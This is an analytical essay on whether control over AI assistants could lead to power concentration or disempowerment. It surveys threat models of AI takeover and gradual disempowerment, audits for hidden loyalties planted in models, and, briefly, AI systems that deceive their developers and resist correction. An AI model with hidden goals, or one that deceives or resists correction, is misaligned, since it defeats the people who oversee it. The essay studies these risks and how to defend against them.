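A commenter on her essay argues that a less dramatic change would be dangerous enough. In the commenter's scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda. The ideologies with the best tools then spread at the expense of the others and become more dogmatic, even though no one falls in love with a chatbot or believes everything an assistant tells them. This could leave a society less able to prevent an existential catastrophe, though it wouldn't be one on its own. Assistants would matter less in this scenario, because censors and propagandists can work through social media and news sites.

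Barnes estimated that persuasion as a separate problem was perhaps ten times smaller than alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers didn't intend. She also suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes that look like alignment failures would involve persuasion across a whole society. The figures are compatible because the first covers only cases where persuasion is the main problem, while the second includes cases where it helps an AI system take power.

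### Losing influence without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI had taken over the work that gave them that influence. In the paper's account, this catastrophe could happen without a plot or a sudden takeover.

Their argument starts from the observation that these systems serve most people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that the systems need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish one has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid enraging them. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for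 roughly 70% of output. Companies make things that people want mainly because people have wages to spend.

If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, wages would shrink, companies would have less reason to sell to ordinary people, and governments could live on taxes from AI companies. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, as is already the case in some oil-rich countries. AI would also be better at pursuing whatever companies and governments already reward, including things that harm people.

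In the milder version, people remain comfortable and may even get richer, but have hardly any say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues count both as existential catastrophes because in both cases humanity would lose the ability to choose its future. Readers who care mostly about people's comfort might not count the milder version as a catastrophe.

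Assistants recommend products, so a company's sales depend on what the software recommends as well as what shoppers want. They also select and explain the news, and some people use them as advisers, therapists or partners. Politicians might ask assistants which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws might become so complicated that citizens would need an assistant to understand their rights. Kulveit and colleagues think all this would leave people much less able to steer their own culture, though they don't consider it obviously bad in itself.

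They add that harmful ideologies have always needed living followers. A movement that ruined its members' lives tended to weaken or lose out to others, which limited the damage. If AI systems could write, spread and act on an ideology by themselves, it could survive even if it was disastrous for people.

All of this could happen without anyone controlling the assistants. Even if a thousand suppliers each offered a perfectly honest assistant, people could still lose their jobs and bargaining power, and their votes could eventually lose their importance. If a few companies came to control what everyone read and bought, that would mostly be a symptom of people having handed over a great deal to AI, and preventing it would leave the economic problem untouched. Culture is a partial exception, because the wide use of assistants would itself do some of the damage there.

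The economy, culture and the state might not keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this could make things worse, because people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Each system can also corrupt the others. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both politicians and public opinion.

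The tobacco example also supports the other side, since many governments eventually restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed their citizens. Their argument describes a way checks could fail but doesn't establish that they would. Voters who still had power could pass laws to protect it, and they would have years to do so if the change were as gradual as the paper's title suggests.

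They might not see the need in time, however. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economists' simulations, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers would be doing better than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power. People might also lose the ability to revolt as a last resort if AI-run police could predict unrest and stop it early, which would make their loss of power permanent. Like most of the argument, this depends on AI that can do nearly everything people do. Companies have a strong incentive to build such AI, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

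### Crises that make each other worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales describes another unplanned route, in which many smaller problems add up to a catastrophe. Bales divides the argument into three claims.

The first, which he calls HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several ways, such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, spreading disinformation, causing accidents, and putting people out of work. To give a sense of scale, he cites the WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is far from a catastrophe, as is each of the other harms he expects in the near term.

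The next claim is INTERACTION, which holds that these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately:

harm of all together ≫ harm₁ + harm₂ + … + harmₙ

Suppose an epidemic by itself would kill 10,000 people, and false medical advice would kill 1,000 in an ordinary year. If the false advice also leads people to ignore quarantine rules, the epidemic might kill 30,000. Together they would then kill 31,000 people, instead of the 11,000 they would have killed separately.

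Bales expects this mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens governments. Constant emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the problems, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what is happening.

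Bales's account doesn't include assistants, but they fit most naturally under the last of these. If most people got their news from assistants that were slanted or shared the same errors, a society would be slower to notice a crisis and agree on a response. A widespread breakdown of assistants would fit among the accidents he describes. In this model, control over assistants could make many other problems worse, but the model would still work without it.

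The final claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales suggests three ways this could happen. Power could become extremely concentrated because institutions are too weak to prevent it. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is in charge any more, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or AI systems could seize control, which would be easier in a society already in chaos.

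He assumes at the start that no single company or country dominates the world. His model therefore doesn't require a monopoly in assistants, and fifty competing suppliers could do as much harm as three if their products were equally unreliable. He drops this assumption for the last claim, so the crises can lead to extreme concentration.

Bales deliberately counts only the bad effects. He acknowledges the obvious objection that there may be good ones too, since AI might improve cyberdefence more than it helps attackers, and assistants might make people better informed. He also acknowledges that one harm can reduce others, as when a dramatic accident frightens governments into regulating AI. He compares his approach to NASA's when it considers how a space mission might fail, because engineers need to know about a plausible fault even if the mission will probably succeed.

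That is a fair defence of making the list, but it means we can't use the model to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. The step from a terrible decade to permanent ruin is also the least developed part of the argument. Societies have been through wars, epidemics and depressions at the same time and recovered, usually because some people or countries could still organise the recovery. Bales's three endings would be permanent only if nobody could do that, and he presents all three as speculative.

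## How likely is such a catastrophe?

Nobody appears to have estimated the chance that control over personal assistants will lead to an existential catastrophe. The available estimates are for related risks, such as AI concentrating power or spreading false information, and most of them are averages of experts' guesses.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

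For each risk they had relevant knowledge of, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 10 points to the top level was putting the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming that they make cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

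| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

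None of the 24 descriptions mentions personal assistants. "Power centralisation" covers both control over powerful AI and the unfair distribution of its benefits. "False information" covers only what AI spreads inadvertently. The study has separate entries for deliberate manipulation of public opinion and for "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts. One expert imagined a scenario close to the worry about assistants, in which people hand more and more decisions to the same tools from two companies, think less critically as a result, and give the companies' owners more influence.

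The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, picked by 23.5% of them, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Disinformation and influence at scale was picked by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality by 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes trusting a system that someone then exploits, ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity.

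### What the 18% means

The 18% chance of catastrophe within five years refers to something much milder than an existential catastrophe. The study counts more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. Over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, and one expert commented that AI-assisted financial scams already cost more than that. Another expert, writing about power centralisation, worried about big companies driving AI start-ups out of business, and rated the resulting losses one level below catastrophic.

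Global "authoritarian lock-in" would also count. It is the outcome on the scale closest to permanent entrenchment, but the answers don't show how the 18% divides between lock-in and lost money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be better grouped with more than 100 million deaths than with one million.

Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments, including one that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, with estimates for 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The participants were different too, which may explain some of the gap. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Of the 826 experts the researchers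 invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 took part.

The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The 95% interval for power centralisation, 12.1% to 24.8%, measures uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinions. The average would be 18% if everyone said 18%, or if one expert in five said 90% and the rest said zero. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and that power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no comparable historical cases.

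In written comments on false information, one expert thought there was a limit to the additional harm, because people already believe plenty of misinformation from other sources. Another doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage below $100 billion over five years.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, points out that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would still be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks, even by the study's milder definition of catastrophe.

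### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the risk is to multiply the chances of the argument's five steps: wide reliance on assistants, few suppliers, someone able to steer them, steering that works, and no correction in time. If each step has a 50% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

At 20% each, it is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%,

or about a hundred times smaller. These are invented numbers, and they still leave out the requirement that the result be permanent. If permanence has a 10% chance, the 3% falls to 0.3%.

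The calculation treats the steps like coin tosses, but several of them depend on the same thing, namely how capable AI becomes. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, AI is so useful that people hand nearly everything to it, and each step has a 90% chance. In the other, assistants remain a convenience and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming should still give each step 50%. But the chance of all five is now

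½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%,

ten times the original answer.

One step can also make a later step less likely. Steering that changes millions of minds is easier to notice, and so to correct, than steering that changes a few thousand. Suppose strong steering has a 50% chance of happening, and correction fails 50% of the time in general but only 10% of the time when the steering is strong. The chance of strong steering that nobody corrects is then 5%, whereas multiplying the two general rates would give 25%. Each probability in the chain should therefore be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

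A single chain of events also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If a seizure of power, uncorrectable beliefs and a slow loss of human influence each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. The real figure would probably be lower, because all three depend on much more capable AI and so would tend to become likely together.

The same problem makes it impossible to add up the Delphi results, in which 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the catastrophes always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, but didn't estimate the combined chance.

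Small errors in the estimate for each step also change the result a lot. Five steps at 40% each give about 1%, while five at 60% give about 8%. People could easily err in either direction. A detailed story can make every step feel natural, leading someone to give each one 80% without considering other ways events could go. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched may instead give the fourth step a low number because the first three seem unlikely, and so count the same doubt several times.

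The number of steps is also a choice, and it can change the estimate. If someone splits each of the five steps in two, each half needs a probability of about 71% to keep the total at 3%. Someone who still assigns 50% to each half gets 0.1% for the same scenario.

So the product isn't very useful as a forecast, but it is more useful for finding out where two people disagree. They may well agree that the market for assistants is concentrated and that companies can steer their assistants, but disagree completely about whether anything would correct that steering.

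### Why would correction fail?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe has to explain why people couldn't stop the harm or recover from it, as well as how it would begin. They use a failure-mode analysis, which traces how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail. They don't estimate the risk.

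Such a catastrophe could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence over the future for good. Assistants are most relevant to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count handing decisions to AI as disempowerment as long as people can still challenge those decisions or take the power back. They don't count even a long period without influence, unless people have permanently lost every realistic way to regain it.

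Their accounting separates sudden disasters from slow ones. In simplified form,

chance of existential catastrophe = *C* × (1 − *Q*) + *G*.

*C* is the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster, *Q* is the chance that people avoid any permanent loss if one happens, and *G* is the chance of a permanent loss without such a disaster. With invented values of 10% for *C*, 95% for *Q* and 1% for *G*, the total chance of permanent loss is (10% × 5%) + 1% = 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from *G*. For assistants, *G* is probably the more important term, and it is harder to estimate because there is no single event to look for.

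Here, meeting that demand means explaining why users, rival companies, journalists, courts and elections would all fail to correct how assistants steer people, and would never get another chance to.

Users can switch assistants, as some did after OpenAI signed its contract with the US Department of Defense. That contract was public, but most people use only one assistant and might never notice a slant in its answers. Even those who noticed could find it too hard to leave. However, switching would fail permanently only if every alternative had the same slant or someone blocked the alternatives. China blocks ChatGPT, but it can do so because the state already had power over the internet.

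Rival companies have a commercial reason to expose slants in each other's assistants, since a deliberate slant that helped one company would give all its competitors something to advertise against. They might not do so if they rented the same model, had picked up the same slant from the same training text, or were following the same government's orders. An accidental slant that they all shared could last for years because no company would gain by pointing it out.

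Journalists would find it hard to collect evidence that an assistant is being steered when every user gets a different slant. But they often rely on insiders, and one employee with a copy of the assistant's instructions could be enough to expose the steering. The people responsible would have to keep everyone who knew quiet for decades. That would become much easier if AI replaced most of a company's staff, as in Forethought's scenarios.

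Courts can order a company to hand over system prompts and training records that outsiders could not otherwise see. Courts are slow, and six years of steering before a judgment could do a lot of damage, but a late judgment can still correct the problem. Courts would fail permanently only if the company or government behind the steering controlled the judges or could safely ignore their rulings.

Elections give voters repeated chances to remove a government that abuses assistants or protects a company that does. A slant in assistants' answers might decide one close election, but winning every later one that way would be much harder, particularly since most of the persuasive effects measured so far fade within months. This check would fail if a government stopped holding fair elections or no longer needed its citizens enough to care about the results. Even now, voters in Germany or Kenya who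 rely on American assistants can't vote out the American officials who have legal power over the companies.

If these safeguards failed independently, all five would be very unlikely to fail permanently. A convincing account of catastrophe therefore needs a common cause for their failure. A dictator with an obedient robot army could disable all of them, but control over assistants would then be at most a contributing cause of the catastrophe.

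Assistants could themselves be the common cause if judges, reporters, voters and the staff of rival companies all relied on the same few. If a reporter asked whether a rumour about the company was worth investigating, an assistant might say no, and it might tell a voter that the reporter was unreliable. Control over assistants matters most in this scenario, but the scenario also has the least evidence behind it. Experiments have shown that assistants can temporarily shift opinions, but not that professionals who rely on an assistant become unable to recognise evidence against it.

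### The case for giving the problem high priority

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, despite high uncertainty about its size and possible solutions. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes three forces that could reinforce each other: people using AI to seize institutions, companies becoming too rich for governments to restrain, and interference with the public's ability to understand what is happening.

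Assistants could contribute mainly by interfering with people's understanding. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a fictional company, Apex AI, wants to merge with a rival, which would give it 60% of the computing power used for AI in the United States. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger. Most of the advisers are weaker versions of the two companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Hadshar thinks a bias like this could also arise unintentionally if nobody checked whether training favoured the company. But she doesn't expect such interference to produce extreme concentration by itself, and she calls it the least studied of the three forces.

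80,000 Hours's high ranking takes into account how bad the outcome would be and how few people are working to prevent it, as well as how likely it is, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably agree with the ranking. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

She also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. AI's ability to persuade or do research may reach a ceiling, so that no developer can get far ahead. People who have power today, including voters and the media, will fight to keep it. Efforts to prevent concentration could also backfire, for instance by giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or by weakening companies in a way that makes it easier for officials to do so. For now, she thinks most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working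 on it directly.

The case for this ranking would be stronger if one developer pulled far ahead of the others and kept its best system to itself, or if an audit found a hidden loyalty in a widely used model. It would be weaker if rivals kept catching up within months even after AI had taken over most AI research. Assistants' answers about their own makers would also be useful evidence. The bias measured in those answers so far is small, and among the companies whose models showed it, the newest models showed the least.

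### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, because people had to build products around them and reorganise their work. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and see it as a tool that people and institutions can keep under control.

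On this view, institutions would have time to respond. If an assistant recommended the wrong clinics, patients would complain, insurers would investigate and regulators would write rules, as they have for other products. Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power and a damaged information environment seriously, but they regard these as social problems that call for ordinary politics. They also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

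The growth of ChatGPT to 1.2 billion weekly users mostly shows how quickly people try a free app, so it is weak evidence against slow diffusion. Handing over a bank account, a medical decision or a government department is a much bigger change. It would count heavily against their view if hospitals, banks and ministries handed important decisions to agents within a year or two and no one could take them back. So would a well-documented case of steering that courts, regulators and competitors all failed to stop. Their view would look much stronger if, in five years, agents still needed approval for every important action and regulators routinely fixed the problems they found.

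### Are other AI risks more urgent?

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes think that misuse or AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, deserves more attention than control over assistants. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover above power concentration among humans. Barnes also thought that persuasion, as a separate problem, was much smaller than the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. A terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon wouldn't need to persuade anyone or wait for a billion people to depend on one product.

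The Delphi results support this view only weakly. Experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, power centralisation 18%, and AI systems pursuing their own goals about 17%. The gap between the first two is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The ranking could also change if the question were about permanent losses instead of losses by 2030, because humanity could recover from a weapon that killed two million people but might not recover from a worldwide dictatorship.

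Some precautions work against several of these risks. For example, an audit for hidden goals could find that a model is loyal to its maker's chief executive, or that it has developed a goal by itself. But reducing one risk can increase another. Hadshar acknowledges that a single dominant developer would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, and that fewer people would have access to dangerous technology. People who worry mainly about terrorism might therefore accept more concentration than those who worry about dictatorship.

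Progress on making AI reliably obedient could change the order of priorities. It would make takeover by AI less likely, but it would also remove the fear that AI would turn on its users, which might deter some people from using it to seize power. Evidence that advanced systems deceive their developers and resist correction would strengthen the case for prioritizing the risk of AI takeover. If developers could instead make a system do exactly what they wanted, it would matter much more who those developers were.

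## What could keep control over assistants dispersed?

Courts and regulators have mostly tried to keep the market for assistants open to competitors. They have done less about what assistants tell their users, and less still about how much people depend on them.

Von Thun, who expects a few companies to dominate agents, co-authored an Open Markets Institute report on what governments could do. In his article about the report, he recommends stopping big companies from favouring their own agents, making services compatible so people can switch, banning invasive surveillance, and requiring agents to act in users' interests. He wants governments to act while companies are still competing, because with earlier technologies governments waited until a few firms had won.

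### Google and the default assistant

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. In 2024, Amit Mehta, the federal judge in *United States v. Google LLC*, ruled that these deals had illegally protected Google's monopoly. Mehta (2025) then ordered remedies that last six years, in an opinion dated 2 September 2025, and issued the final judgment on 5 December.

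Chatbots had become popular between the two stages of the case, so Mehta extended the remedies to them to stop Google from using its power over search to win that market too. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the final judgment, he rejected Google's proposed wording, which would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to a phone maker unless the phone also came with Gemini. Google also can't make payments or app licences depend on a manufacturer keeping rival AI products off its devices.

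Each default contract has to end after a year, so that competitors get a regular chance to bid. Apple can sell Google the default in Safari and give the default in Siri to another company.

Google also has to share parts of its web index, and data about people's searches, with qualified competitors. Those competitors must meet security standards, accept audits and show every year that they still plan to compete. The default deals had brought Google more searches, which gave it more data to improve its results, and the better results attracted still more searches. Sharing the data is meant to undo some of that advantage.

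The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google hadn't had to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The technical committee overseeing the process hadn't set licence terms or privacy safeguards. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the committee told the court that AI companies could receive Google's search results while the system blocked "grounding". Assistants need search results largely for grounding, which means basing a model's answers on retrieved text. A rival that can't do this would presumably gain much less from the remedy.

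Google has appealed and wants AI companies excluded from the data sharing. The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

Google can still pay to be the default, so a yearly auction helps a start-up only if it can outbid one of the world's richest companies. Mehta rejected a ban on payments because he expected it to harm third parties. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states that sued object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

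Mehta also declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, show users a menu of search engines, or stop favouring its own products. In September 2026, another judge refused to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange. So American courts seem more willing to regulate how Google behaves than to make it smaller.

### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission moved faster when Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. In March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called too high for them to sustain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*. On 9 June, while still investigating, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

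In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said it would appeal. It also complained that the order gives some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for, according to The Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI*.

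Meta has a point about who benefits from reopening WhatsApp to other assistants. Small European assistants can reach WhatsApp's users again, but so can ChatGPT, which already has more users than any other assistant. Someone in Lyon can now choose ChatGPT over Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which is a real choice of product, but OpenAI and Meta both answer to the American government.

The Commission used ordinary antitrust law, but the EU also has a newer law for large platforms, the Digital Markets Act. It sets rules in advance for companies the Commission designates as gatekeepers, and it can cover virtual assistants. Gatekeepers have to let other companies' products work with theirs in certain ways. For example, a company that makes a phone's operating system might have to give a rival assistant the same access as its own. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit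 us?* describes the law as a possible basis for such access. But Goodman notes that the law's compatibility rules have been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

### One purchase under the AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal is Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act. It would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint their own agent, and require the platforms to maintain an "interoperable interface" through which the agent can work. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

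Suppose a runner wants to buy shoes on Amazon through an agent from a small start-up. This is how the purchase would work under the June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026):

1. The start-up registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may accept the start-up's own declaration at first. The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate it.
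2. The runner appoints the agent and limits what it may do. She might let it spend up to $120 on shoes but not change her account settings. Amazon has to be able to verify the request, and she can withdraw her permission at any time.
3. The agent connects through the interface. It gets no more access than the runner has herself. If Amazon's own agent has a better connection, Amazon has to offer competing agents an equivalent one.
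4. The agent compares shoes. It has to follow her instructions and can't put its own benefit ahead of hers. It also can't use her data for advertising.
5. The agent buys a pair and records what it did. The runner can ask to see the record.

Amazon could set security standards and charge for unusually heavy use, in proportion to its costs. If it rejected the agent as insecure, it would have to tell the start-up and the FTC why. The start-up would have 14 days to fix the problem and could also appeal to the FTC.

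Goodman traces the idea back to telephones. In 1968 an American regulator made the telephone monopoly let customers connect their own devices to its network. A 1996 law let people keep their number when they switched phone companies. Both rules increased competition without breaking up a network or deciding what people could say on it.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. It is now before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm.

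The firm points out that the bill leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than they expected, the customer, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's maker could have to cover the loss. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract.

Another weakness is that the draft counts people who run their own agents as providers, so someone using OpenClaw on a home computer would apparently have to register with the FTC before the agent could use Amazon's interface. That would discourage the people who depend least on big companies. It would also give one federal agency a list of every agent allowed to use companies' official interfaces, and the power to remove agents from it. The draft allows removal only for violating the duties it sets for agents, but a government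 that wanted to punish an agent's maker might find a violation.

### Requiring loyalty

The duties in the purchase above resemble those of a lawyer or doctor, who must put the client's or patient's interests first. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed similar duties for online platforms, which they called "information fiduciaries", years before agents existed. In a one-page summary of the bill, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls for agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" because they have access to people's email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

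Companies couldn't escape these duties by putting a waiver in their terms of service. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a minor breach affecting a million users could become very expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push companies away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees.

The draft's wording has gaps, however. It prohibits an agent from acting to benefit "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but the agent is software, and its maker would collect any commissions. A court would probably still stop most such commission deals, because the draft also prohibits foreseeable harm to the user and actions that go against the user's reasonable expectations.

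The larger gap is that the duties apply only to agents managing someone's dealings on a platform. If an assistant gave a slanted answer about an election without touching any of the user's accounts, the bill probably wouldn't cover it. Congress might struggle to close that gap. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strongly signalled that the Constitution protects platforms' choices about what content to show, and companies could argue that it protects an assistant's answers too. This is one reason American reformers prefer rules about access, which don't regulate what a company says.

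Even a perfect duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce, because users rarely know what a loyal agent would have chosen. A record of the agent's actions helps, since it could show that the agent looked at 40 pairs of shoes and bought a sponsored one, though not necessarily why.

### Published rules and outside audits

Companies could also publish the system prompts and behaviour rules they give their assistants. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident, and Anthropic publishes guidelines for Claude. Researchers can then compare an assistant's behaviour with its stated rules, and employees can point to a written rule when somebody asks them to break it.

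But outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one running on the company's servers, or that every user gets the same one. The prompt also doesn't show how the model was post-trained. If a company had trained its model to defend the company, the prompt could contain no sign of it.

For that, outsiders need audits. The simplest kind puts questions to the assistant from many test accounts, but it can easily miss steering aimed at a small group. Suppose a company slants its answers for one user in a thousand, for example local officials. An auditor with 500 realistic test accounts, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the target, would have a

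1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of including even one affected account. With 3,000 accounts, the chance would be 95%. If the company selects its targets by something the auditor can't imitate, such as years of conversations, no number of accounts is enough.

Test accounts also need to differ in the user traits that affect a chatbot's answers. CounterPunch, a political magazine, cites an MIT study from February 2026 in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. An auditor who wrote every question like a university graduate would have missed the difference.

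Better audits would let trusted outsiders inspect the training data, the model and the records of who changed what. Audits might still miss a well-hidden loyalty, but they would make planting one much riskier, because several employees would have to do it without leaving a trace.

The auditors also have to be independent. Under Warner's draft, the FTC can't recognise a certifier that gets most of its revenue from any single platform or agent provider. A certifier that got 30% of its revenue from each of three companies it was supposed to check would pass this test, even though together they supplied 90% of its revenue.

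Srinivasan's proposal for "assistant neutrality" would require less of companies. Users could easily change which assistant a phone's button or wake word opens, and assistants would disclose the sources behind their answers. Srinivasan also wants published figures on how often assistants disclose them. She thinks existing American consumer protection law could support these rules, which matters because the Google judgment doesn't cover how an assistant puts its answers together. Disclosure wouldn't rule out slanted answers, though, because a slanted answer can still cite good sources.

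### Liability for false answers

In June 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary ruling that Google is liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. According to Wired, as quoted by CounterPunch, the court considered the summaries Google's own new statements, based on a misreading of online material. On that reasoning, a company whose software writes the answer can't say that somebody else wrote the falsehood, as the operator of a search engine that only lists links can.

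This gives companies a reason to fix errors without requiring a regulator to decide in advance what is true. It could affect many people, since a Pew Research Center survey found that about 60% of Americans read AI summaries in search results.

The ruling is preliminary and comes from one regional court. Liability for falsehoods also does little to prevent steering, because an assistant can mislead people by leaving things out. People can't sue over a clinic missing from a list if they don't know it was missing. Companies might respond by making their assistants avoid criticising anyone rich enough to sue, which would protect powerful people better than everyone else.

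### Governments as customers

Governments could buy assistants from several suppliers. This would matter most in Forethought's coup scenario, where a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses. If half the bases used a different adviser, the officers would have to hack both. Otherwise, staff at different bases would get conflicting accounts and start phoning each other.

An agency could use two assistants from different suppliers without a new law, though none of the measures described so far requires it. The agency would have to pay for duplicate contracts and security checks, and staff would have more trouble sharing work. The protection would also be much weaker than it looked if both assistants used the same model or data centre. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to write security, logging and incident reporting into their contracts with agent suppliers, and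 a government could add a clause requiring suppliers to disclose shared models or data centres.

A government that is a large customer of every supplier also has influence over all of them. The Trump administration's order on "woke AI" already uses federal purchasing to influence AI companies. Buying from many suppliers therefore helps protect a government from those companies, but gives citizens less protection from the government.

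### Portable memory and assistants on the user's own device

People will find it easier to leave an assistant if they can take its memory with them. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people take data they have provided to a company, but it doesn't clearly cover what the company has inferred, such as that a user avoids morning meetings. Those inferences are a large part of what makes an assistant hard to leave.

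In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, the software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske argues that even a full export isn't enough. He wants people's memories stored separately from the start, where the model's maker can't see or analyse them without permission. He accepts that a few companies may always make the best models, because they are so expensive, but he worries that the same companies also hold everyone's memories. OpenClaw already keeps memories separate from the model.

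Making an assistant's memory portable would be a good way to weaken lock-in, but it wouldn't remove any slant in the model. Users would still have to send the model enough of that memory to get a useful answer. A complete, portable record of someone's life would also be valuable to thieves, and a malicious new agent could learn in a minute what the old one had taken years to infer.

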